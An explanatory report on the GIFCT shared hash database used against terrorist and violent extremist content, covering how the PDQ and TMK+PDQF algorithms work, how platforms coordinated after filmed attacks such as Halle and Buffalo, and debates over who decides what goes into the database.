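A diagram from Facebook's technical documentation, reprinted in Hypha's *Similarity at scale*, arranges matching methods by how deeply they analyse a picture, from exact hashes at the shallow end to machine learning at the deep end. PDQ and PhotoDNA are closer to the shallow end. They compare how pictures look without trying to identify what the pictures show.

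### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

PDQ is a perceptual algorithm that uses a discrete cosine transform and gives a quality score, which is where its name comes from. It works in five steps.

1. It shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. It converts the colours to shades of grey. The brightness of each pixel is 0.299 times its red value, plus 0.587 times its green value, plus 0.114 times its blue value.
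3. It smooths the picture and reduces it to a grid of 64 by 64 points.
4. It describes the grid as a mixture of wave-like patterns of light and dark, some broad and some fine. This is the discrete cosine transform. It keeps 256 numbers, which measure the strength of the broadest patterns.
5. It finds the median of the 256 numbers, then writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

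As a smaller example of the last step, suppose there were only four numbers, 9, 2, 7 and 4. Their median is 5.5, so the hash is 1010. Saving the picture in another format might change the numbers slightly, to 8.6, 2.3, 6.8 and 4.1, but the first and third are still above the median, so the hash is still 1010. A bigger change to the picture might give 5, 2, 7 and 6. The median is still 5.5, but the hash is now 0011, which differs from the original in two places.

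This is why PDQ tolerates small changes. Compressing or shrinking a picture mostly affects fine detail, which PDQ has already discarded. Raising the contrast multiplies all 256 numbers by about the same amount, so the same ones stay above the median.

The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. PDQ's documentation recommends treating two pictures as a match if the distance is 31 or less. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, used 30, but the difference hardly matters. Half the bits in a normal PDQ hash are ones, so if one bit changes from 1 to 0, another has to change from 0 to 1. Distances are therefore almost always even, so very few pairs have a distance of exactly 31.

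Dalins and colleagues, who worked for the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from real police investigations into child abuse. After the images were converted to other file formats, 99.96 percent of the copies were within the threshold, and nearly 95 percent had exactly the same hash as the original. PDQ also recognised most shrunken copies, except for very small thumbnails, and most copies with a few added letters. It did much worse with heavier edits of the kind its designers call adversarial, which people make to avoid detection.

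PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, based on how much detail it contains. A nearly blank frame gets a low score. Companies can ignore such frames, which would otherwise match many unrelated pictures.

### How often would unrelated pictures match by chance?

If PDQ set each of the 256 bits for a picture by tossing a coin, the strings for two pictures would differ in 128 places on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, would be √(256 × ½ × ½), or 8. Most pairs would therefore differ in between 112 and 144 places.

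The threshold of 31 is 97 below the average, or about 12 standard deviations. The probability that two random strings are that close is about 1 in 10³⁷. A platform that checked a billion pictures a day against 330,000 images in the database would make 330 trillion comparisons daily, and could still expect to wait far longer than the age of the universe for one chance match.

Real pictures do produce false matches, because their hashes are not random. Photographs often share a broad arrangement, such as a bright sky above dark ground or a face in the middle of a plain background. PDQ records these broad patterns, so the hashes of pictures with the same arrangement tend to share many bits.

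Dalins and colleagues looked for this effect by averaging each of the 256 bits over large collections of images. For random hashes, every average would be close to one half. Instead, some bits were 1 more often than 0, or the reverse, especially in the police collection. The imbalance was smaller when they combined that collection with about 322,000 images of legal pornography and 596,000 general photographs. They suggested that each genre has its own typical features, and gave passport photos as an example. Terrorist propaganda is also a genre, in which groups reuse the same flags, logos and layouts, so false matches are probably more common among their pictures than among holiday photos.

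Suppose, for example, that two pictures share 160 bits because they have the same layout, while the other 96 bits are random. The average distance between such pictures would be 48 instead of 128, and about one pair in 3,000 would fall within the threshold. That is still rare, but far more likely than 1 in 10³⁷.

Even a low error rate can produce many errors on a large platform. If users upload 100 million harmless pictures a day and the system wrongly matches one in 100,000 to something in the database, it will produce 1,000 false matches. If users also upload 500 copies of material in the database that day and the system finds them all, two out of three matches will be wrong. This is a good reason for human review, particularly of matches close to the threshold.

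A correct match can also lead to a bad decision, because PDQ can detect that two pictures are nearly the same, but not why somebody posted them. Improving the algorithm would not help with this.

### Searching hundreds of thousands of hashes

An exact hash is quick to look up because a computer can sort the list and go straight to the right place. With MD5, it can rule out 99.6 percent of the entries after reading the first eight bits. A PDQ search is harder because two matching hashes may differ in any bit, including the first.

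A method called multi-index hashing avoids this problem. Suppose the computer cuts each 256-bit hash into 16 pieces of 16 bits. If two hashes differ in at most 31 bits, at least one pair of corresponding pieces must differ by no more than one bit, because two differences in every pair would make at least 32. The computer can therefore search for corresponding pieces that are identical or one bit apart, and compare whole hashes only when it finds a match. Dalins and colleagues found that multi-index hashing cut search times on their images by about a third compared with checking every hash, and that the saving grew as they added more images.

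Newer software is much faster. According to its developer, the open-source program *yume_pdq* can hash a picture and search ten million PDQ hashes in about 20 milliseconds of processor time, given a suitable processor. Nobody else seems to have confirmed that figure. Ten million is several times the number of hashes in GIFCT's database, so search speed is unlikely to stop a company from checking images.

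### How TMK+PDQF recognises a video

TMK+PDQF represents a video with one fixed-size summary of all its frames, rather than a separate PDQ hash for each frame. The summary also records the order in which things happen, using a mathematical method called the temporal match kernel (TMK). According to AImageLab's *LAMV is being used at Facebook to detect harmful content* (2019), researchers at Facebook and an Italian university laboratory developed the technology together.

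TMK+PDQF first converts a video to 15 frames per second, which would turn the 17-minute Christchurch broadcast into about 15,300 frames. It then processes each frame with PDQF, a version of the PDQ algorithm that leaves out the last step, so each frame keeps its 256 numbers instead of 256 ones and zeros.

Next, the program averages each of the 256 numbers over all the frames. The resulting list of 256 numbers takes up one kilobyte and summarises the look of the whole video. According to Facebook's documentation, this list alone is enough to tell most videos apart.

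A plain average contains no information about order. A video that shows a flag for a minute and then a speaker for a minute has the same average as one that shows the speaker first. TMK+PDQF therefore also computes many weighted averages, in which each frame's weight depends on when it appears. The weights rise and fall over the course of the video, some quickly and some slowly. If the two halves of the video are swapped, the flag gets the weights that the speaker had, and the averages change. The weighted averages take up another 256 kilobytes.

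To compare two videos, the program first multiplies their short lists together number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by each list's geometric length. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, as with (1, 2) and (2, 4), and 0 when the products cancel out, as with (1, 2) and (2, −1). It can go as low as −1.

If the score is above 0.7, the program compares the weighted averages, which give a second score between 0 and 1. The videos match only if that score is above 0.7 too. Most videos fail the first comparison, so the program seldom needs the slower second one. A high score means that two videos are similar, whereas PDQ indicates similarity with a low distance.

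Dalins and colleagues also tested this algorithm, using 3,366 police videos. It recognised every copy they had converted to a different format, compressed more heavily or reduced to half the original size. When they removed the first five seconds, it still recognised nearly all the videos, and gave almost perfect scores to those longer than about five minutes. Like PDQ, it did much worse after heavier edits. On a laptop, computing a hash took about one fortieth of the video's running time, which would be about 25 seconds for the Christchurch broadcast.

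The main drawback of TMK+PDQF is the size of its hashes, which are about 8,000 times as large as PDQ hashes. One PDQ hash for each of 330,000 images would take up about 11 megabytes, less than many photographs from a modern camera. One TMK+PDQF hash for each of 78,000 videos would take up about 20 gigabytes. That much storage might be a burden for a small platform, but hardly for a large one.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, also publishes a simpler algorithm called Video PDQ, or vPDQ. It compares individual frames and counts how many are similar. This should work better when someone uploads a short part of a long video, because the frames in that part still resemble the originals even if their average differs from that of the whole video. Thorley mentioned vPDQ in 2023 as an example of improvements members were developing, but it is not among the examples on GIFCT's current page.

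GIFCT matches attackers' manifestos and other documents using an algorithm that computes a hash from the text of a PDF. Documents with similar wording get similar hashes, so changing a few sentences does not prevent a match.

### What the database contains

At the end of 2024, the database held about 2.3 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items: some 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 texts from PDFs. That is an average of between five and six hashes per item. One reason is probably that companies hash the same item with several algorithms. Another is that each slightly different copy of a file needs its own exact hash, even if the copies look the same.

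In early 2023, by Thorley's count, the database covered about 280,000 images and 90,000 videos. That was 50,000 more images and 12,000 fewer videos than less than two years earlier. Members had been reviewing old entries and removing those they no longer needed, which may explain the fall in videos. A member may also withdraw a hash because privacy law required it to delete the original video and it can no longer check whether the hash was right.

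About 13 percent of the hashes had a label linking them to a particular attack, and four attacks accounted for more than 97 percent of these. The approximate numbers in the table are calculated from percentages that GIFCT published.

| Attack | Share of hashes with an incident label | Approximate number of hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Killing in Udaipur, India, June 2022 | 40.38% | 120,000 |
| Christchurch mosques, March 2019 | 30.68% | 90,000 |
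| Supermarket in Buffalo, New York, May 2022 | 15.63% | 50,000 |
| Synagogue in Halle, Germany, October 2019 | 10.90% | 30,000 |
| Seven other attacks together | 2.4% | Under 10,000 |

Facebook counted only about 800 visually distinct versions of the Christchurch video in March 2019, but the database now has more than 100 times as many hashes of it. Some of these hashes must represent versions that companies found later, and many are probably exact hashes of files that look the same to a viewer. The number of hashes does not measure how widely a video spread, because a video that one company hashed thoroughly may have more entries than one that millions of people saw.

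Thorley was more cautious than GIFCT's current page about whether anyone could reconstruct the original material from a hash. He wrote only that this was not easy, and mentioned indications that some hashing algorithms were vulnerable to AI systems that try to reverse them. This is plausible for perceptual hashes because they preserve the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture. A rough likeness made from a hash would not be much use as propaganda, but it could reveal something about the people in the picture. GIFCT therefore has a privacy reason, as well as a security one, to limit the database to members that have signed its information-sharing agreement.

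### What matching misses

Edited copies, like the screen recordings of the Christchurch footage, are the most familiar problem. A company can loosen its matching threshold to catch more of them, but it will also get more false matches. It can also hash every new version it finds, as Facebook did, but this works less well against the few people who keep making new versions.

Short clips are also hard to match, because an algorithm that summarises whole videos may find little similarity between a 17-minute video and a ten-second clip of it in a news programme. Comparing single frames helps but requires many more comparisons. Matching the sound, as Facebook did after Christchurch, might help too, but in 2023 Thorley described audio as a gap in the shared database.

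A company cannot match end-to-end encrypted messages on its servers, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them and the company never has a readable file to hash. Two of the services that GIFCT's members offered at the end of 2024 were encrypted messengers. Their operators can still check profile pictures and other unencrypted material, and investigate reports from users. They could also put matching software on users' phones, but they would then be inspecting messages they had promised not to read.

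Links present a similar difficulty, since a platform that hosts only a link to a video has no file to hash. GIFCT therefore let members add web addresses to the database, and Bitly, which shortens links, joined in 2024. However, a shared address identifies only one location, so if someone uploads the same video elsewhere, members need the new address too.

New material is the hardest case, and it now includes AI-generated pictures and videos as well as livestreams like the one from Christchurch. Once a company has found and hashed an AI-generated video, other members can recognise copies of it as they would any other video. But one person can generate many different videos with the same message, and a hash of one will not usually match the rest, so someone has to find each video before members can recognise copies of it.

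Machine-learning software that analyses what a video shows could find some of this material, but it needs more computing power and makes mistakes of its own. Thorley reported in 2023 that GIFCT was investing in AI tools alongside hashing.

The AI developer Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). An AI company could, for example, use the database to recognise known propaganda that people upload to a chatbot. The database would help little in judging a new picture that the company's own model produced.

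## What do the platforms do together when an attack is filmed by the attacker?

Hash matching can find copies of a video only after somebody has found the first one. So when an attacker films a killing, the platforms have to tell one another quickly that a video exists, and then share its hashes. In March 2019 they had no agreed routine for this. GIFCT wrote one that year, the Content Incident Protocol, based on what its members had improvised after Christchurch. It remained the highest level of GIFCT's Incident Response Framework until September 2025.

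### When GIFCT activated the protocol

GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* lists four conditions, and GIFCT activated the protocol only when all of them held:

1. A terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event had happened offline.
2. The attacker or an accomplice had livestreamed or recorded video of it.
3. The video showed murder or attempted murder.
4. People were sharing the video on a member's platform, or so widely elsewhere that it seemed bound to reach one.

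None of the conditions depends on the attacker's motive, so the companies do not have to decide within hours of a shooting whether the gunman is a terrorist. In September 2022, for example, GIFCT activated the protocol after a man in Memphis, Tennessee, streamed part of a series of shootings on Facebook. Commentators saw no ideological motive, according to *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a report by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator.

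Only GIFCT's Operating Board, made up of company representatives, could activate the protocol. GIFCT then told every member and the relevant governments that an attacker's video was circulating. Members could add hashes of the video and related material to the shared database, under a label for that attack, and they kept one another informed while the protocol was active.

In 2019 GIFCT also used the protocol's criteria to expand what members could put in the database. The inclusion rule had been based on the UN's sanctions list, and GIFCT extended it to cover attackers who filmed their own violence.

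GIFCT ended an activation once members could confirm that the volume of copies had clearly fallen. It then held a debrief to look for improvements. Members could keep adding hashes after the activation ended.

The companies rehearsed the protocol in September 2019, before its first real activation that October. At Europol's headquarters in The Hague, they worked through a six-part scenario with European police and governments from outside the EU, testing the protocol alongside the EU's own. A second rehearsal followed in Wellington in December.

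### The two lower levels

At first the framework had only this one level, which applied only to video. In October 2020 a man murdered Samuel Paty, a French schoolteacher, and posted a photograph of his victim online. European authorities activated the EU's crisis protocol over the material, and by October 2022 they had not activated it for anything else. GIFCT's list of activations has no entry for the murder.

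GIFCT added two levels in 2021, one of them for photographs and other non-video material. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022), a debrief on the Buffalo attack, credits its Crisis Response Working Group with the idea and sets out the criteria for all three levels.

| Level | Material | What it showed | Could members add hashes for the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Incident Protocol | Live or recorded video by the attacker or an accomplice | Murder or attempted murder | Yes |
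| Content Incident | Other material by the attacker or an accomplice, such as photographs, audio or text | Murder, attempted murder or violence from the attack | Yes |
| Incident | Related material, including bystander footage, or none if the attack drew international media attention or seemed to have a significant online side | Possibly unclear | No |

The two upper levels also required the material to be on a member's platform, or so widely available that it was bound to reach one.

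GIFCT did not always follow the wording of its levels closely. In June 2022 attackers in Udaipur, India, killed a man and released a video of the killing. Such a video seems to fit the highest level, but GIFCT declared a Content Incident, which is a lower one. This made little difference, since members could share hashes at either level. The Udaipur attack also accounts for more hashes in the database than any other, so an attack's level was a poor guide to how much material would follow.

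### Halle, October 2019

GIFCT first activated the protocol on 9 October 2019, after a gunman attacked a synagogue and a kebab shop in Halle, Germany. His stream on Twitch lasted about 35 minutes.

The activation came about seven hours after the attack began, although Tech Against Terrorism's account on VOX-Pol describes it as immediate. The attack began at around midday in Germany, and GIFCT gives the activation time as 1.09 pm on the US east coast, which was early evening in Germany. Twitch had probably removed the recording within an hour or so of the attack, but people had already downloaded copies and shared them elsewhere.

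The researcher Megan Squire found that about 15,600 accounts had watched the video on Telegram, not counting private channels. When Tech Against Terrorism wrote its account, the video was still available on Telegram, 4chan, BitChute and the forum Kiwi Farms. Edited versions also appeared on Twitter during the day. However, most smaller services removed the video promptly, and several had found it with help from larger companies.

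Tech Against Terrorism's director, Adam Hadley, believed that sharing the hash had probably kept the video from going viral. He may be right, but the large platforms may also have had few copies because few people tried to post them. Nobody published a count of blocked uploads, which could have settled the question.

The *Daily Mail* published security-camera footage of the attack and photographs of a victim's body. The protocol did not apply to this material because the attacker had not made it.

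### Buffalo, May 2022

On 14 May 2022 a white supremacist killed ten people and wounded three others at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. He closely imitated the Christchurch attacker, wearing a helmet camera and copying large parts of that attacker's manifesto.

In a diary attributed to him, the attacker first considered Facebook but chose Twitch, noting that people could watch it without an account. YouTube was less open to someone like him because it required at least 50 subscribers to stream from a phone. About half an hour before the attack, he invited people to the private server on the chat service Discord where he kept the diary, and fifteen people clicked on the invitation. Discord told Ofcom that nobody had reported him or the server before the attack.

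His stream lasted almost 25 minutes, with the shooting only at the end. Twitch cut it off less than two minutes after the violence began. The violence was on air for roughly two minutes, which Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022) incorrectly gives as the length of the whole stream. Twitch counted at most 28 viewers.

This was much faster than Facebook's response after Christchurch or Twitch's own after Halle, but someone, probably one of the few viewers, had already recorded the footage. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated the platforms' role using thousands of pages of subpoenaed documents. According to BuzzFeed News, her report found that two minutes was long enough for people to copy and spread the footage.

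#### What GIFCT and its members did

GIFCT activated the protocol at 4.52 pm, which Ofcom puts at about two hours after the attack. Before then, GIFCT and its members were exchanging information about the shooting and preparing in case it met the conditions. Members could also remove the video under their own rules without waiting for GIFCT.

When it activated the protocol, GIFCT alerted all its members, the US government and its own Independent Advisory Committee. It made a public announcement at 6.04 pm, saying it had activated the protocol because the attacker had apparently made the video, the video showed attempted violence towards people and it was on members' platforms. GIFCT ended the activation at 6.31 pm the next day, after 25 hours and 39 minutes, based on the time since the attack and what members reported about attempts to upload new versions (GIFCT, 2022).

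In those 25 hours, members added hashes for about 870 visually distinct items (about 740 images and 130 videos). GIFCT counts hashes as one item if the images or videos behind them look the same or nearly the same to a person. It saw the number as a sign that people had made serious efforts to produce new variants, but not as a measure of how widely the video spread.

The two hours before activation, when copies were already spreading, are harder to judge. GIFCT could not activate until it had evidence that an attacker's video was on a member's platform, or on its way to one, and its board had then approved the step. In its debrief, GIFCT described itself as a small organisation with limited capacity and said it had been trying out several commercial services that could alert it to attacks sooner.

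#### Where the video went

Ofcom reports that millions of people saw the footage and that copies appeared on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, TikTok, WhatsApp, Telegram, BitChute, the video-hosting site Streamable and other services. Michigan Public (2022) reports that the attorney general's investigators also looked at Rumble, another video site, as one of the services that had displayed graphic footage or parts of the attacker's writings.

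Some of the companies qualified this account when they spoke to Ofcom. TikTok said that most of the related material its British users viewed was not graphic. Twitter said that sympathisers of the attacker had captured and spread the video, whereas it attributed most views of the Christchurch video to verified accounts.

Facebook said that people had mainly posted links to copies on other sites, not the video itself. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that monitors extremism, also found a YouTube video that sent viewers to BitChute, and posts on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Reddit that offered the footage to anyone who clicked a link, followed a private account or sent an email.

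The database could do little about links, and the small sites they led to were usually not GIFCT members. Tech Against Terrorism, which alerts platforms whether or not they are members, had found 105 copies of the stream and the manifesto on 26 platforms by 19 May.

GIFCT already knew about the weakness. In 2021 it had announced that members would be able to share hashes of manifestos in PDF form, terrorist groups' branded publications, and web addresses where Tech Against Terrorism had found terrorist content. None of this was ready when the attack happened. Members could share hashes of images of the manifesto, but they could not match the 180-page document itself, which the attacker had put on Google Drive.

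The Memphis footage, four months later, spread much less than the Buffalo video. GIFCT had activated the protocol in both cases, and Ofcom concluded that the industry's response seemed to have had very little effect on how far each video spread. It thought the Buffalo video had spread further because of a small group of dedicated supporters. That may well be right, but the comparison can't show that the protocol had no effect, because both videos might have spread further without it.

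#### What New York proposed

The New York Attorney General's *Investigative Report on the role of online platforms* came out in October 2022. Attorney General Letitia James and Governor Kathy Hochul wanted New York to make it a crime for attackers to film their attacks and to penalise people who repost the videos. They also wanted platforms to take "reasonable steps" against violent criminal content in return for legal immunity for what users post, according to Next TV's *N.Y. Governor, Attorney General Seek New Social Media Restrictions*.

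They also revived the idea of delaying live video. At Buffalo, a delay of more than two minutes would have kept every viewer from seeing the killings if Twitch had still cut off the stream as quickly. Whether it would have depends on how Twitch learned of the attack. A delay would not have slowed software that checks video as it arrives, but it would have held up viewers' reports, an objection Facebook raised in 2019. Ofcom lists proactive detection, round-the-clock review and user reports among Twitch's methods, but does not specify which one identified this stream.

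### How often GIFCT has used the framework

GIFCT shares information about many attacks without formally activating the framework. By June 2022 it had contacted members about more than 270 violent events in 41 countries and had activated the framework's highest level three times, for Halle, Buffalo and a 2020 shooting in Glendale, Arizona. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), it and its members exchanged information about 113 events in 2025, 14 of which led to an activation.

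The next table separates the activations that let members share hashes of an attacker's material from those that involved only information and support. It uses the names of the categories GIFCT introduced in September 2025. The 2026 figures are a count of the entries in GIFCT's running list, *Incident Response Activity*.

| Period | With hash sharing | Information and support only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
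| 2019 to 2024 | 8 Content Incident Protocols, 2 Content Incidents | 11 Incidents | 21 |
| 2025 | 1 Content Incident Protocol, 1 Perpetrator Content Incident | 5 Incidents, 6 Incident Advisories, 1 Digital Footprint Incident | 14 |
| 2026, to 10 November | 10 Perpetrator Content Incidents | 11 Incident Advisories, 7 Digital Footprint Incidents | 28 |

The early figures are slightly uncertain. GIFCT's report for 2024 includes activations for Mumbai in February and Aleppo in December. Its running list leaves both out but also has 21 entries up to the end of 2024, because it includes Christchurch, as a prototype of the highest level, and one Incident that the report's total seems not to have counted.

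Either way, the increase is large. In about ten months of 2026, GIFCT activated the framework over attackers' own material as many times as it had in the previous five-plus years. More attackers may be filming themselves, but GIFCT had also widened its criteria, hired incident-response specialists and gained members whose platforms might carry a video. The counts alone cannot show how much each factor contributed.

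The number of hashes that members add also varies greatly between activations. GIFCT (2023) reported that they added three, all of the same video, for a bank shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, in April 2023. They added 99 for a stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. For a livestreamed stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow, on 16 December 2025, they had added 6,652 by the end of that month. A small number could mean that the companies contained a video early, or that hardly anyone wanted to share it.

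### The 2025 revision

In 2024 GIFCT asked a working group to review the whole framework with the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, a US research centre. Many participants were concerned that people would use AI to generate false or altered material around attacks. According to GIFCT's summary, they also discussed the growing share of violence linked to people who radicalise themselves and to accelerationists, who hope violence will speed up the collapse of society.

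Neither development fitted the old levels well, which worked best when one identifiable attacker had made one genuine video. A convincing fake could spread before anyone knew what had happened, and a person who had radicalised alone might leave years of posts on several services but no film of the attack.

GIFCT (2025) announced the new framework on 24 September 2025, with three types of activation:

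- A **Perpetrator Content Incident** is for material that the attacker made and that relates directly to the attack. It replaced both the Content Incident Protocol and the Content Incident, and it is the only type that lets members add hashes under a label for the attack.
- A **Digital Footprint Incident** is for an attacker who had a significant presence online but did not produce media as part of the attack. Members can compare what they know about the attacker's activity on different services.
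- An **Incident Advisory** is for attacks about which information is very unclear, or which have no obvious end. GIFCT can change it to another type when it learns more.

GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes the types as non-hierarchical, meaning that none ranks above the others. This makes sense after Udaipur, where the second-highest level produced the most hashes. The new framework also has a type for cases where an attacker's accounts may matter to platforms even though there is no video. If the Buffalo attacker had kept the same diary on Discord but not filmed himself, the old framework would have offered only the catch-all Incident level.

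The published definition of a Perpetrator Content Incident does not require the material to show murder or attempted murder, so it is probably wider than the two levels it replaced. The Operating Board still makes the decision, although the executive director now takes part when needed. Members also receive a bulletin after each activation, with background on the attack and, where possible, details their moderators and investigators can use.

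#### Footage from bystanders

Under its old criteria, GIFCT could not class an attack as anything higher than an Incident if only bystanders had filmed it, however graphic the footage was or however fast it spread. Under the revised criteria, such an attack can lead to an advisory, but members still cannot share hashes of the footage under a label for the attack.

On 10 September 2025, for example, a gunman killed the political activist Charlie Kirk in front of an audience in Orem, Utah. People in the crowd filmed it, and their videos spread across social media within minutes. GIFCT lists the Orem attack as an Incident Advisory. People who came across the videos by accident saw a man being killed, as viewers of the Buffalo video did, but GIFCT's joint response was different because bystanders, rather than the attacker, had filmed the killing.

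GIFCT has good reasons to treat attacker and bystander footage differently. An attacker who films a killing usually wants an audience, so a platform that removes the video denies him part of what he wanted. A bystander may be documenting a crime or warning others, and newspapers and investigators may need the footage. GIFCT bases its taxonomy on areas where members broadly agree, and they would probably find it harder to agree on bystander footage. Each company can still restrict such footage under its own rules, but the joint system helps least with some of the videos that ordinary users are most likely to see.

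### How governments' protocols fit in

The EU agreed its crisis protocol in October 2019, the month of the Halle attack. Any member state or Europol can activate it, whereas companies decide whether to activate GIFCT's. The EU protocol is also broader in that it applies to terrorist and violent extremist content that spreads virally, whoever filmed it. This may be why it covered the material about Paty's murder when GIFCT's protocol did not.

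On 4 March 2026 a ministerial meeting of the EU Internet Forum endorsed a revised version and renamed it the EU Online Crisis Response Framework. Taking part remains voluntary for police forces and companies, The Brussels Times reported. The framework includes early warning alerts and puts more emphasis on protecting victims online, and it is meant to respect freedom of expression and the public's right to information. Victims need that protection even when an attack happens far away. After the Buffalo attack, people sent Christchurch survivors the videos of both attacks, along with hateful messages.

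The industry protocol is linked to the public ones mainly through notification. GIFCT reported alerting the US government and its own advisory committee in response to the Buffalo attack. In response to the Louisville attack a year later, it also alerted the people responsible for the EU's protocol and for the Christchurch Call protocol that sets out how governments and companies should communicate in a crisis. GIFCT also belongs to the EU Internet Forum. Britain has its own procedure, in which the government works with a specialist police unit, the affected companies and GIFCT.

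An activation can also affect platforms that aren't GIFCT members. Tech Against Terrorism normally alerts platforms only to material from groups, people or attacks that democratic governments or international bodies have designated as terrorist. When one of what Ofcom calls the three major crisis protocols (presumably GIFCT's, the EU's and the Christchurch Call's) is active, it also sends out links to the attacker's video and manifesto, as it did for the Buffalo attack. These alerts reach small sites that cannot use the hash database.

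None of these protocols can force a company to remove anything, but regulators have some powers of their own. After Buffalo, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent removal notices for copies of the video and manifesto. EU legislators added crisis measures late in the negotiations over the Digital Services Act, a law on how platforms deal with illegal and harmful content. According to *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022), a paper by the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, these measures were meant to give regulators more power during a crisis but had attracted little attention.

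Ofcom already regulated Twitch, TikTok and BitChute in 2022 under British rules for video-sharing platforms. It reviewed how all three had handled the Buffalo video and decided not to open formal investigations, but it kept pressing BitChute about how well its safety measures worked. In October 2023, almost 17 months after the attack, Ofcom announced that BitChute was improving them (Ofcom, 2023).

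## Who decides what goes into the database, and who can check it?

GIFCT's taxonomy distinguishes attackers' footage from bystanders' footage. Moderators at member companies decide whether a particular image or video fits the taxonomy's rules. Their decisions can affect what people post on dozens of services, so it matters who writes the rules and whether anyone else can find mistakes.

### From a list of groups to a description of content

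Governments have never agreed on an international definition of terrorism, so GIFCT's founders used a UN sanctions list as common ground. According to GIFCT's taxonomy report (2021), members could add a hash only if they had removed the image or video from their own service as terrorist content and an entity on the list had produced it. The companies therefore did not need to agree on which groups were terrorist.

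GIFCT has described the list in different ways. The 2021 report refers to the Security Council's consolidated list, while GIFCT's report for 2024 refers only to the narrower UN 1267 list of people and groups tied to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. The consolidated list includes the Taliban, but the 1267 list does not, because the UN moved them to a separate list in 2011. According to the 2021 report, nearly all the early hashes came from material related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, the Islamic State or other groups that the UN had designated.

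Either version of the rule left out most far-right material. The Security Council had not sanctioned white supremacist groups, and many far-right attackers do not belong to any group it could sanction. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, who wrote one of the papers in the 2021 report, call such extremism "post-organizational". A list of names helps platforms identify material from ISIS, which has a name, a logo and its own media operation, but not material from an attacker nobody had heard of before he started shooting.

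The database also accepted only images and videos, although far-right attackers often publish documents. Anders Breivik released a 1,518-page document before he killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. The Christchurch attacker named Breivik as an inspiration, and was himself named as one by the man who killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, later in 2019. When GIFCT reviewed its rules in 2021, members could share hashes of the Christchurch video but not of the Christchurch attacker's document, which had inspired the El Paso gunman.

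| Stage | What members could add | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | Images and videos by entities on the UN list | An ISIS execution video |
| From 2019 | Also an attacker's or accomplice's own recordings of an attack | The Christchurch video |
| After the 2021 report | Also attackers' manifestos and terrorist groups' branded propaganda, including PDFs | The Christchurch manifesto as a PDF |

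GIFCT prepared the last of these changes by interviewing every member and commissioning papers from outside researchers. Two academics, Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole, drew on those papers to recommend rules that would apply to any ideology in any country and consider both what the material contained and who made it. GIFCT has since moved in that direction, and members can now justify a hash by linking it to an entity on the UN list, the type of behaviour the material shows, or an attack for which GIFCT has activated hash sharing.

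It is difficult to tell how much this corrected the imbalance. In July 2021, material from the Christchurch and Halle attackers made up 6.6 percent of the database. At the end of 2024, hashes labelled Christchurch, Halle or Buffalo made up about 7 percent. These figures may not be fully comparable, because GIFCT did not specify whether the 2021 percentages counted hashes or distinct items. The 2024 figure also leaves out any far-right propaganda that members added without linking it to an attack, and GIFCT's breakdown by behaviour and by attack does not show how much of that there is.

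### What the labels cover

GIFCT uses four behavioural labels. The definitions in the table date from 2021, when all four applied only to material from entities on the UN list. The hash counts are calculated from GIFCT's percentages for the end of 2024.

| Label | Definition in 2021 | Share at the end of 2024 | Approximate number of hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | Content that glorifies, praises, condones or celebrates attacks after the fact | 75.94% | 1.6 million |
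| Graphic violence | Murder, execution, rape, torture or serious bodily harm inflicted on defenceless people | 16.65% | 350,000 |
| Recruitment and instruction | Material that seeks to recruit followers, guide them or instruct them operationally | 5.27% | 110,000 |
| Imminent credible threat | A public, specific, imminent and credible threat against non-combatants or civilian infrastructure | 2.14% | 45,000 |

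The percentages are shares of the 91 percent of hashes that had a behavioural label, so glorification accounted for about 69 percent of the whole database. Glorification was already the largest category in 2021.

Glorification is also the category that depends most on interpretation. Moderators can label something a threat only if it is specific, imminent and credible, and a recruitment video usually includes a call to join something. But they can label an image as glorification if it merely condones an attack. A portrait of a dead militant might be praise from a supporter, an illustration in a news story or a family's memorial. The moderator who hashes it may know how it was used, but the hash will match the portrait in all three cases.

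ISIS and similar groups made many videos celebrating their own attacks that clearly fit the definition, so a large share does not by itself show that members use the label too freely. The worry is about less obvious cases, and nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the 1.6 million hashes are like that. In an article on the removal of the Christchurch videos, Just Security, a US website on law and national security, found the lack of public information particularly troubling because the major platforms defined terrorist content so broadly. It also cited Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, who had criticised how Facebook classified organisations as terrorist, calling it inconsistent with international humanitarian law.

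### One list for many platforms

Some critics object to the shared database even if its entries are accurate. Emma Llansó, then director of free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, made this case in *Platforms Want Centralized Censorship. That Should Scare You*. She argued that bodies like GIFCT serve partly to stave off wider government regulation, and that centralised control over content is a threat in itself. In her view, the internet supports free expression because it is decentralised and has room for many different platforms. Someone whose video breaks one site's rules can post it on another site with different rules, but that becomes harder if both sites consult the same database.

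GIFCT replies to the charge that a central body deletes content everywhere by saying that each member still decides for itself what to do about a match. This answers the charge, but less well when a company blocks matches automatically, because it then acts on the judgement of the company that added the entry without making its own. Even when a moderator reviews the match, one with little time may defer to the label that a larger company has attached.

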